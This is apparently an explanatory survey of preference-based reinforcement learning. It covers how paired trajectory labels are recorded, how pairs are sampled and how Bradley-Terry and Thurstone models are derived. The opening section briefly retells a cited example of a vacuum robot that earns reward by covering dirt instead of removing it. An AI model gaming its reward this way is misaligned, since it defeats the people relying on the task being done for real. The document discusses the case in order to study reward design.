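# Human preference labels over pairs of trajectories: how the data are formed, sampled and modelled

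## What does a preference label over two trajectories record?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine a task from a person's comparisons. The person looks at two attempts at the task and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many such choices to estimate what the person values. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts instead from a reward function, a formula that scores each step the machine takes, and good reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for removing dirt but detects dirt only through a camera, so it earns the same reward for covering the dirt up. Another reason to use comparisons comes from experiments cited in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), in which people found relative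 judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them, partly because a scorer has to remember a scale and the remembered scale drifts.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot must carry a parcel across a small grid. The depot and the customer's door lie in the same row, four moves apart, and a flower bed fills the second cell along the way. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the cell the robot occupies and whether it still holds the parcel. An *action* is what the robot does in that state, here one move north, south, east or west. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy from the depot until the parcel reaches the door produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions.

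Suppose the customer's wishes fit a *reward function* that gives −1 for each move, a further −5 for entering the flower bed and +10 for the delivery. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Run A goes straight through the flowers in four moves, so its return is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. Run B goes around them in six moves (one north, four east and one south), so its return is 10 − 6 = 4. A customer who watches both runs and prefers B has chosen the run with the higher return. The learner receives only the moves and the customer's answer. The reward function is an assumption about why the customer gave that answer.

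A *segment* is a stretch of a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its *partial return*. How two runs compare depends on the segment chosen. Over the first two moves, the partial returns are −7 for run A and −2 for run B. Over the last two moves, which don't include the trampling of the flowers, both are 8.

### The record

The customer's answer goes into a record with three parts: trajectory 0, trajectory 1 and a *preference label*. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a dataset of N such records as

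$$\mathcal{D} = \{(\tau^{n,0}, \tau^{n,1}, o^n)\}_{n=1}^{N}$$

where each τ is a list of states and actions and the label *o* is 1 if the annotator (the person who answers) preferred trajectory 1 and 0 if the annotator preferred trajectory 0. With run A in the first place and run B in the second, the customer's record is (A, B, 1). No reward appears in it. Zhan and colleagues also allow the hidden reward to belong to the trajectory as a whole, with a sum over steps as a special case. That suits qualities such as the coherence of an essay, which no single word has.

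Psychologists collected paired comparisons decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to place handwriting specimens, weights or shades of grey on a scale using only judgements of which of two had more of some quality. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest to sensory testing, where small comparisons are preferred because tasters tire, and credits Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. Reinforcement learning researchers began using comparisons of behaviour in the early 2010s. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal framework, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had an expert rank each new demonstration by the agent against the best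 one so far. In the same year Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for preferences between pairs of short runs from a common starting state, although the expert in their experiments was a program. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then trained neural networks on hundreds to thousands of human comparisons of clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and clip comparisons became the standard experiment.

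Papers code the label differently. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses 0 if the first trajectory won, 1 if the second won and 0.5 if the two were equal. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 if the first won, −1 if the second won and 0 if they were equal. If someone merges datasets that use these two codings without converting the labels, every 1 copied from one to the other will indicate the wrong trajectory.

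Datasets also differ in how they handle annotators who cannot choose. Christiano and colleagues split the label equally between two clips when the annotator called them equally good, and discarded the pair when the annotator could not compare them. *CHOP* (2026), a dataset of alternative paths for a robot from one camera view, drops both "no preference" and "both bad". *PAWS* (2026) gave its annotators no way to declare a tie, so they had to pick one trajectory.

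### Fixed data and growing data

A dataset is *offline* when the trajectories and labels both exist before learning starts. According to Kang and colleagues, the agent cannot try anything new during training, and the trajectories can come from mediocre or even random *behaviour policies*, the rules for acting that produced the data. The setting that Yang and colleagues describe as standard has a pool of trajectories without rewards and a set of labelled pairs cut from that pool. The learner can use the pool to learn how the world responds to actions, but it can learn what the annotator wants only from the labels.

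In online collection, people label trajectories while the agent is still learning. In the loop that Akrour and colleagues used, the agent demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the demonstration, and the agent updates its model of the expert and picks a new policy to show. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: the agent kept acting, people compared clips of its behaviour, and a reward model was repeatedly refitted to their answers.

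When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, using simulated labels for this test, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and played the same rally over and over. The agent kept acting after the labels were fixed, and moved into behaviour that they did not cover. A fully offline learner gets neither new labels nor new trials, so it cannot discover by acting that its estimate is wrong. The size of the harm may differ between the two cases.

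Someone can also save the log of an online run and train on it offline later. The data are fixed by then, but earlier answers influenced the choice of later pairs.

### Complete runs and clips

What counts as a complete run depends on the machine. For a robot, it is the sequence of positions and motor commands from the start of a task to its end. A run in simulated control can be long. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses whole three-lap races in which the agent starts twentieth and chases nineteen opponents, and it excludes two races that the agent did not finish.

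For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the trajectory is the complete response. The record then needs a fourth part, the context, because a response means little without the request it answers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) stores the context, response A, response B and the label.

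A software agent reads files, writes code, runs it and responds to errors, perhaps over dozens of steps. Its trajectory is the full log of that work. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 human comparisons that include trajectories of this kind. Each record contains the user's prompt, the logs of two anonymous models, the websites they built and the user's vote. Users voted for a website after spending between one and ten minutes with the websites, so the label records a preference between websites and applies to the logs only indirectly.

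Much of the experimental work uses far shorter material. For *PAWS*, ten people each compared 50 pairs per task, drawn from 100 segments of a simulated robot arm pressing a button or opening a door. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) takes its labels for simulated movement and manipulation tasks from two public collections, with 500 pairs for some datasets and 100 for the rest. The items in these pairs are 100 timesteps long, but the paper calls them trajectories, so readers have to check the length rather than rely on the term.

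Raters can compare more clips than whole trajectories in the same amount of time. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one to two seconds, and the average query took three to five seconds to answer. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in earlier experiments on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so the team looked for the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

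Clips leave out later consequences of the actions they show, as in the example of the robot's last two moves. They can also be hard to read. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected this was because the short clips were confusing. Clips also usually begin in different states, so an annotator may prefer one because the agent acted well or because it started somewhere better. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could deal with such pairs in practice. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues agreed that different starting states make labels harder to interpret, but reported that their method could handle them. Comparing two complete responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because both start from the same state.

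### What one label leaves out

A label does not record the size of a preference. If the flower-bed penalty is *p*, run A has a return of 6 − *p* and run B has a return of 4. A customer who makes no mistakes prefers B whenever *p* is more than 2, so penalties of 3 and 300 produce the same label.

Some data collectors also ask how strong the preference is. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model, not a person, compares the logs of two coding agents, picks a winner and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. Without such grades, researchers have to infer the strength of a preference from many labels together, using an assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in value between the two.

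The label does not identify the step that caused it either. Runs A and B contain ten moves between them, and the customer gave one answer covering all ten. Working out which states or actions were responsible for the preference is the *temporal credit assignment problem*. According to Wirth and colleagues, trajectory preferences make the person's job easier but leave the algorithm with this problem as its main difficulty. Any solution requires an assumption that the data do not supply. Bewley and colleagues, for instance, estimate a return for each trajectory, divide it evenly among the timesteps, and average the shares of similar timesteps across trajectories.

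The label also doesn't record the reason for the preference. The customer may have liked run B because it spared the flowers or because it arrived from the north, and (A, B, 1) fits both. Written instructions only partly narrow down the reason. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) told participants to consider whether a robot's behaviour was reasonable, whether the motion was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. Demonstrations from the new method won 69.68% of the comparisons against demonstrations by remote control. Because each participant combined all the criteria into one answer, we can't tell from that figure how much each criterion mattered.

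### The fields around the label

The bare three-part record has no place for other facts about a comparison: which trajectories it involved, who answered, which trajectory the annotator saw first or on the left, when the answer came, and how the collector chose the pair. These facts are easy to record at the time but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

Trajectory identifiers matter because the same trajectory can appear in many pairs. N trajectories allow N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 trajectories can yield 4,950 labels, and without identifiers a reader could mistake these for comparisons of 9,900 separate trajectories. Bewley and colleagues represent a dataset as a graph in which each label is an arrow from the losing trajectory to the winning one.

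*HumanTracker* (2026) shows how detailed records help in splitting preference data into training and test sets. Six doctoral researchers compared 6,000 pairs of clips of simulated humanoid motion, and the team then mirrored each pair left to right, which doubled the records to 12,000 without adding human judgements. Because every clip kept the identifier of its source motion, the team could put all clips of one motion, mirrored or not, in the same set. They could also balance the split by annotator, clip length and the pair of controllers that produced the motions.

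A preference label should record who gave it, because pooling labels can hide disagreement between annotators. Bradley reprints data from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roasts from hogs on three diets, with each judge comparing each pair of diets five times. One judge chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. Pooled across judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near indifference. Bradley's analysis attributes the effect of diet to disagreement between the judges, which can't be detected from the pooled counts.

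Display order matters because people do not always look at both options. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* used logs from a code editor that offers two completions, and kept only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second, since a programmer can accept the first without reading the other. This filter requires a record of the display order. It also leaves only labels that favour the second position, so the remaining data cannot be used to measure how strongly position influenced the choices.

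Thurstone started from the observation that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Christiano and colleagues worried that their contractors' uneven work rates may have concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. They chose most of their queries by drawing ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and keeping those on which their reward models disagreed most. *HumanTracker* used a balanced schedule instead. A set of hard cases and a balanced set can have the same format but very different win rates.

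Estimating what people value from such records therefore requires knowing how the pairs are formed, how a label depends on the two trajectories the annotator sees, and how the samples depend on each other when they share a trajectory, an annotator or a history of earlier answers.

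## How are trajectories chosen and paired before anyone labels them?

Before an annotator sees a pair, the collector decides which trajectories to gather, which to keep, which to pair and how to display them. These decisions set the *comparison distribution*, which is how often annotators see each possible pair, regardless of how they label it.

### Where the trajectories come from

A pool can come from a single behaviour policy, even a random one, and bad runs can still contain moments worth preferring. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) recorded 1,000 runs in which a cart with a pole hinged on top was moved at random. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 steps out of 200. Using labels on segments of these runs, they trained a policy that balanced it for 111 steps.

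Other pools mix human and machine trajectories. The pool in *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) contains 636 runs of a simulated robot arm moving a can into a bin, 416 demonstrated by people and 220 generated by machines.

Trajectories can also come from an agent's training history, which runs from its first failures to its best attempts. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) trained agents on four simulated tasks and asked 62 people to compare the stored attempts. In one task, a car starts facing right and has to reach a goal in a random position. The car succeeded more easily when the goal was ahead, so most successful attempts stayed in a narrow corridor in front of the start. The reward function fitted to people's labels penalised leaving that corridor, and an agent trained on it sometimes drove straight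 ahead when the goal was behind it. Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion, because staying in the corridor was correlated with success but did not cause it. They suggest rebalancing the pool of attempts.

With language-model agents, collectors can run several models on the same task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this to build a benchmark of tool-using trajectories in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, also varying the system prompt and the random seed. These natural runs make up 70% of the trajectories. The team produced the rest by deliberately damaging runs, for instance by dropping one of the user's constraints or repeating a failed tool call unchanged.

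Collectors then throw some trajectories away. Lyu and colleagues kept only successful runs and removed human demonstrations longer than eight seconds. Their annotators could compare smoothness or collisions but never compared a success with a failure, so the labels contain no direct evidence that placing the can is better than not placing it.

### Pools that grow during labelling

If labelling starts while the agent is still producing trajectories, early trajectories get more than their share of labels. Suppose a collector asks for two labels each time a run finishes, until there are 100 runs and 200 labels, and always draws at random from the pairs available at that moment. The first two runs have no competition at the start, while the last run arrives when only two labels remain. Bewley and Lecue derive the expected number of labels for a pair. Counting each pair once and allowing repeats,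 it comes to

$$\frac{2k}{n}\left(\frac{1}{m-1} - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where *k* is the total number of labels, *n* is the final number of trajectories and *m* is the position of the later trajectory of the two. The pair made of the first two runs can expect 3.96 labels. A pair that includes the last run can expect 0.0004. About 74% of the labels compare two runs from the first half of the pool, although only 25% of the possible pairs do. Since a learning agent usually starts badly, most of the labels would sort bad runs from worse ones.

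Bewley and Lecue correct this *earliness bias* by labelling in batches. Each pair in a batch must include at least one trajectory that arrived since the previous batch, and the number of labels in each batch is proportional to the number of new pairs. If there were a batch after every ten runs, the first would contain 2 labels and the last 38, and every pair would have about the same chance of being labelled.

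### Random pairs and pairs with a common start

The simplest pairing rule draws two trajectories uniformly at random, so the comparisons reflect the make-up of the pool. If 90 of 100 trajectories are clumsy and 10 are skilful, 81% of the pairs contain two clumsy trajectories and fewer than 1% contain two skilful ones. Annotators would spend most of their time judging behaviour that the final policy should avoid.

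A collector can instead pair only trajectories that share a start state or a task. Wang and colleagues pair trajectories that answer the same request with the same tools, so neither has an easier task. Under this rule, pairs that cross tasks have zero probability of being sampled. The labels can therefore rank attempts at each task, but they don't directly compare a good attempt at one task with a good attempt at another.

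### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Shin and colleagues' method, OPRL (Offline Preference-based Reward Learning), selects the pairs on which their reward models disagree most. They first label a few random pairs of segments and fit several reward models to the answers, identical except for their random starting values. Each model then predicts the winner of many candidate pairs. If a fraction *p* of the models predict that the first segment will win, the disagreement is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the models agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The annotator labels the pair with the highest disagreement, and the team refits the models and repeats the search. OPRL applies this measure to a fixed pool, whereas Christiano and colleagues had earlier used it while their agent was still acting.

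Counting votes ignores how confident each model is. Two models that give the first segment a 51% and a 49% chance of winning split the vote as evenly as two that give it 99% and 1%. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried *information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. It is almost zero for the first pair of models and about 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1, for the second.

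Their main tests used labels that a program computed from the true reward. They used only 10 labels for one maze, 15 for another, and 200 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the scores below, 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches a random policy.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
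| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but their own figures for merging traffic show random pairs doing better. The gains also depended on how they measured uncertainty. When they replaced the set of models with a single network and randomly switched off parts of it to get varied predictions, pairs chosen by disagreement did worse than random pairs on four of the five tasks.

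They chose these tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs for offline learning, because the reward mattered in them. On most of the D4RL datasets they checked, an agent did about as well when every reward was replaced with zero or the average reward. A good score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the labels or the pairing rule.

### Simulated pairs

OPRL can only show annotators trajectories already in the pool. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate new ones without interacting with the real environment. Their method, Sim-OPRL, first uses the recorded runs to fit a model of how the environment responds to actions. For each of several reward functions that fit the labels so far, it trains a policy that does well in the model. It then picks the policies whose simulated runs the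 reward functions disagree about most, and the annotator compares those runs. This shifts the comparisons from what the behaviour policy did towards what a good policy might do.

Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each rule needed to bring a policy within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Environment | Uniform pairs | Most uncertain pairs in the pool | Simulated pairs |
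|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a small test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |

In a simulation of sepsis treatment, simulated pairs needed 225 labels and uncertain pairs from the pool needed 642.

The savings depend on the environment model. In the Star MDP, the number of labels needed rose sharply when Pace and colleagues fitted the model to fewer recorded runs. They also had to penalise simulated runs that entered poorly known states, since labels on those would have been wasted. Annotators judge simulated events, which Pace and colleagues consider an advantage in medicine, where showing experts synthetic patients may be easier than giving them access to real records.

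Their theory helps to explain why choosing uncertain pairs from the pool sometimes fails to help. They prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The part of this limit that comes from reward errors is multiplied by 1 for uniform pairs and by at most 1 for uncertain pairs. The guarantee for uncertain pairs is therefore never worse, but it may be no better. Because the guarantee covers only the worst case, a result like the one for merging traffic is still possible.

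### Ranked lists

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) use each answer to choose the next pair. Their method, LiRE, inserts new segments one at a time into a ranked list. The annotator first compares the new segment with one from the middle of the list. If the annotator prefers the new segment, it is next compared with one from the middle of the upper half; if the annotator prefers the other, the next comparison comes from the middle of the lower half. If the two tie, they share a rank. After a few answers the new segment has a place in the list, and its order relative to every other segment in it follows without further comparisons, provided that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

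Under this rule, annotators repeatedly see segments near the middle of the list, because every search starts there. They also compare each new segment with others that are progressively closer to it in value.

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark, using segments of 25 steps and labels generated by a program. With 500 labels, the average success rate was 40% for independent random pairs and 75% for LiRE. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 44% and 83%.

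Part of this gain comes from LiRE's modified Bradley-Terry formula, which uses a segment's total estimated reward where the standard formula uses the exponential of that total. Choi and colleagues tested the ranked list and the new formula separately and together on four tasks with 500 labels. Average success was 30% with neither, 40% with the list alone, 49% with the formula alone and 73% with both. In a small human test, one of the researchers gave 200 labels under each pairing rule for a button-pressing task. With the standard formula, success was 38% with random pairs and 78% with ranked lists.

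The same experiments cast doubt on choosing pairs by disagreement when more labels are available. OPRL averaged 43% over the eight tasks with either 500 or 1,000 labels, about the same as random pairs. Shin and colleagues had found their gains with far fewer labels and on other tasks, so the choice of pairs may matter most when labels are very scarce. Choi and colleagues also suspect that on some tasks OPRL keeps selecting similar segments that are hard to tell apart.

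A wrong answer early in the search for a segment's place in a ranked list sends the segment to the wrong half of the list, which mislabels many of the derived pairs. Even so, when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the answers on two tasks, LiRE's performance dropped less than that of random pairing. Annotators also can't extend the same list in parallel, because each question depends on the previous answer.

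### Strong against weak

Wang and colleagues wanted pairs that would test automated judges, so they matched strong trajectories with weaker ones. Three language models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the team took the median. Pairs one point apart counted as hard, and pairs two or more points apart counted as easy. To keep judges from passing the test by favouring the longer or tidier trajectory, the team balanced the pairs by length and by the share of text that came from tools, and included weak trajectories written in the same style as strong ones. They made some of these weak trajectories from top-scoring runs by changing a little of the agent's text to introduce one fault, without changing the tool calls.

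A final pass kept only the pairs whose winner a separate language-model judge confirmed. The remaining pairs therefore exclude ties and most cases on which reasonable judges would differ. That suits a benchmark, which needs a defensible right answer, but these pairs can't show how often people are indifferent between two trajectories.

### Two hundred labels for a hundred trajectories

Suppose a collector has 100 trajectories and can pay for 200 labels. Drawing pairs uniformly at random without repeats covers 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs, about 4%. Each trajectory appears in four comparisons on average, but the number varies by chance. One or two trajectories will probably never appear, and about five will appear eight times or more. The comparisons will link nearly all the trajectories that do appear into a single network, so the collector can estimate their values on one scale.

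For same-start pairing, suppose the trajectories come from 20 start states, with five runs each. Five runs make ten pairs, so the 20 groups contain 200 pairs, and the budget covers all of them. Each trajectory is compared with the four others from its start state. No pair connects one group with another, so to place all 100 trajectories on one scale, the learner has to assume that the same features of behaviour matter for every start state. Bewley and Lecue avoid disconnected groups by requiring each new pair to include a trajectory that already appears in a labelled pair.

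Building a ranked list uses the labels on fewer trajectories. If there are no ties, inserting a trajectory into a list of 31 takes up to five labels, and inserting one into a list of 32 takes up to six. Of 200 labels, 195 are therefore enough to rank 43 trajectories, and the remaining five may not be enough to insert another. The list implies an order for 903 pairs, but these all follow from the 195 labels, so they are not 903 separate pieces of evidence. The other 57 trajectories get no labels, and ranking all 100 could take 573.

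Ties greatly reduce the number of labels needed to build the list. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, the lists had only about nine levels, and each label added 0.474 new segments and produced 11.33 pairs on average. At the same rates, 200 labels split over two lists would give the collector about 95 trajectories and 2,270 pairs.

### How the pair appears on screen

Bewley and Lecue showed short videos side by side, looping without a time limit. They hoped to weaken people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

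Lyu and colleagues studied how the videos are displayed, and began by watching 12 people compare 36 pairs of robot-arm videos. One participant treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault at first, but changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. Another missed a light collision between the can and the table. The order of the pairs can therefore change what the labels mean, and annotators can only judge what is visible in the video.

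The team then built an interface that shows varied pairs first, offers buttons that jump to events such as collisions, and charts each trajectory's most unusual feature. In a test with 42 people, half used this interface and half used plain side-by-side videos. Each person labelled 105 different pairs in ten steps, each ending with a repeat of a pair they had already labelled. People with the new interface repeated their earlier answer 89% of the time and took about 16 seconds per pair, compared with 79% and about 12 seconds for people with plain videos. The two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

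The two groups differed in display, order and feedback, so we can't tell which of these helped. More consistent labels also aren't necessarily closer to what the person values. For example, if the screen highlights path length, people may start to judge by it.

### Human-labelled collections and their cost

The test by Lyu and colleagues produced 4,410 labels, not counting repeats, but they cover only 30 trajectories of up to eight seconds each. The 435 possible pairs received about ten labels each on average.

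A larger group of people labelled pairs of segments from D4RL's simulated walking and maze tasks through Uni-RLHF, a crowdsourcing platform. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on these labels in *PrefMoE*. They report that there were 100 annotators, who could prefer either segment or call them equal. One of the models they compare learned from 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments. They designed their own model to handle two problems in such labels, disagreement between annotators and inconsistent answers from the same annotator over time.

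For the tool-using agents, language models supplied the labels and people checked a sample. Two annotators each read 291 pairs from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, whose trajectories run from 2 to 64 turns. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.86 on refusals of unsafe requests and 0.71 on complex planning, with the other two categories in between. These figures don't show how often either annotator agreed with the language models' labels. The earlier filtering had removed many unclear pairs, which probably raised the annotators' agreement with each other.

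Reading long trajectories takes a lot of time. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether agents operating computers and phones had completed their tasks, in runs of up to 100 steps. People judged each trajectory individually rather than stating a preference between two. Three annotators judged each of the 1,128 trajectories after reading every screenshot, action and written thought. All three agreed on 75%, and senior reviewers examined the rest. The team kept 1,019 trajectories after roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes for each one kept. A second review of the hardest cases still found 18 wrong verdicts.

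An annotator has to read both trajectories in a pair to compare them. An annotator who already knows one may need to read only the other, so collectors have a practical reason to use the same trajectory in many pairs.

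## Why treat a preference as a probability, and how is the model fitted?

People sometimes change their answer when they judge the same pair twice. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, participants who watched plain side-by-side videos contradicted themselves on about one in five repeated pairs. A model in which people always prefer the trajectory with the higher return cannot fit a dataset that contains both "B over A" and "A over B", whatever the reward function. Treating the label as a random draw whose probability depends on the two returns allows both answers, and their frequencies indicate how far apart the returns are.

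### The link function

Zhan and colleagues write this assumption as

$$P(o = 1 \mid \tau^0, \tau^1) = \Phi\big(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0)\big)$$

where *r* is the score of a trajectory and Φ, the *link function*, increases with the difference in scores. Swapping the two trajectories in the record should not change anyone's preference, so Φ(*x*) and Φ(−*x*) must add up to 1, and equal scores must give a probability of one half.

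The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), as the link. If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 1, the difference is 2, so the annotator prefers the one with the higher return with probability σ(2) = 0.88. In the delivery example, runs B and A have returns of 4 and 1, so the customer prefers B with probability σ(3) = 0.95.

Randomness in the customer's answers makes the strength of a preference measurable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a flower-bed penalty of 3 makes the returns differ by 1, so the customer chooses B only 73% of the time, while a penalty of 300 makes that choice practically certain. If the link function is right, we can distinguish these penalties using enough labels on similar pairs. We couldn't distinguish them from this comparison if the customer never erred, because they would choose B under either penalty.

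### Deriving the logistic form from Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his *choice axiom* in 1959. It holds that taking options away does not change the relative odds of those that remain. If *p_T*(*i*) is the probability of choosing option *i* from a set *T*, the probability of choosing it from a smaller set *S* is

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

Suppose a customer who chooses among three runs picks A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. If C is removed, the axiom gives B a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

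The logistic form follows in two steps. Give each option a positive number *v* proportional to its probability of being chosen from the full set. For a pair, the axiom then becomes

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 0) = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + v_0}$$

Each *v* is positive, so we can write it as e^*r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *v*₁ then gives 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀))), which is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

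Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if B beats A at odds of 3 to 1 and C beats B at 2 to 1, C must beat A at 6 to 1. This can be checked against data. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model, including one by Good in 1955 that starts from this multiplication of odds alone.

### Deriving it from noisy impressions

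In Thurstone's theory, each option gives the annotator an impression equal to its true score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the stronger impression. The preference probability takes the logistic form if the noise terms are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−*x*)).

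To generate Gumbel noise, draw a waiting time *Y* from the exponential distribution with mean 1 and take −log *Y*. The annotator then prefers trajectory 1 when

$$r_1 - \log Y_1 > r_0 - \log Y_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{Y_1}{e^{r_1}} < \frac{Y_0}{e^{r_0}}$$

Each side of the last inequality is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate *v*₁ = e^(*r*₁) on the left and *v*₀ = e^(*r*₀) on the right. Trajectory 1 therefore wins if its clock rings first. Adding up over every time *t* at which that could happen gives

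$$\int_0^\infty v_1 e^{-v_1 t}\, e^{-v_0 t}\, dt = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + v_0}$$

which is the same formula as before.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and shows that other noise distributions also work for pairs. The axiom requires Gumbel noise only when people also choose among three options. A dataset of pairs therefore can't show that the noise is Gumbel, even if the logistic curve fits perfectly. It also can't reveal noise that the two impressions share. If a good mood makes both runs look better by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same.

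Thurstone assumed normal noise, which makes the link function the cumulative normal curve. He treated this as provisional and suggested that others try triangular and other distributions. Hamilton and colleagues describe later arguments that noise is roughly normal when an impression averages many small signals, and usually roughly Gumbel when the strongest of many signals determines the impression.

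Hamilton and colleagues report that models fitted with the logistic and normal curves are usually very similar. If the difference in scores is divided by 1.7 before the normal curve is applied, the two curves nearly match for small differences, and a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 under both. At a difference of 6, the worse option wins about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 4,800 under the normal curve. The choice of curve matters most when the difference is large, and summing rewards over long trajectories can make it very large.

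### The score of a trajectory

Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to clips by using the sum of the per-step rewards as the score:

$$P(\tau^1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}$$

Their sum has no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the annotator doesn't care when things happen within a clip. They note that a discount would also be reasonable.

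Zhan and colleagues allow a more general score, which can be any function *r*(τ) of the whole trajectory. This gives the learner less information, because the score of one trajectory need not reveal anything about the score of another that shares most of its steps.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study scores that combine per-step values by a known rule. One rule multiplies zeros and ones, so a single failed step makes the whole run worthless. They prove that an offline learner may then need a number of trajectories that doubles with each extra step, even if it sees each run's outcome directly and not just comparisons. (An annotator may also judge something other than the return, such as how far each decision fell short of the best one available.)

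Many papers multiply the score by an *inverse temperature*, β. At β = 0 the answers are random. As β grows, the higher-scoring trajectory becomes more likely to win, and in the limit each label is a hard constraint that the winner's score is at least as high as the loser's. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive this version in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They assume that people's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average, then pick the distribution with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β.

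### Long trajectories and unequal lengths

The Bradley-Terry formula has the same amount of noise for trajectories of any length, but the difference between two sums of rewards can grow with length. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 0.1 at every step. Over 10 steps the returns differ by 1, and the better trajectory is preferred with probability 0.73. Over 100 steps they differ by 10, and the probability is 0.99995. A labeller would then prefer the worse trajectory only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and few people are that reliable.

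Dividing the sum by something that grows with length weakens this effect. The table shows the probability that the better trajectory is preferred, again with a gap of 0.1 per step.

| Score | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Average reward | 0.52 | 0.52 |

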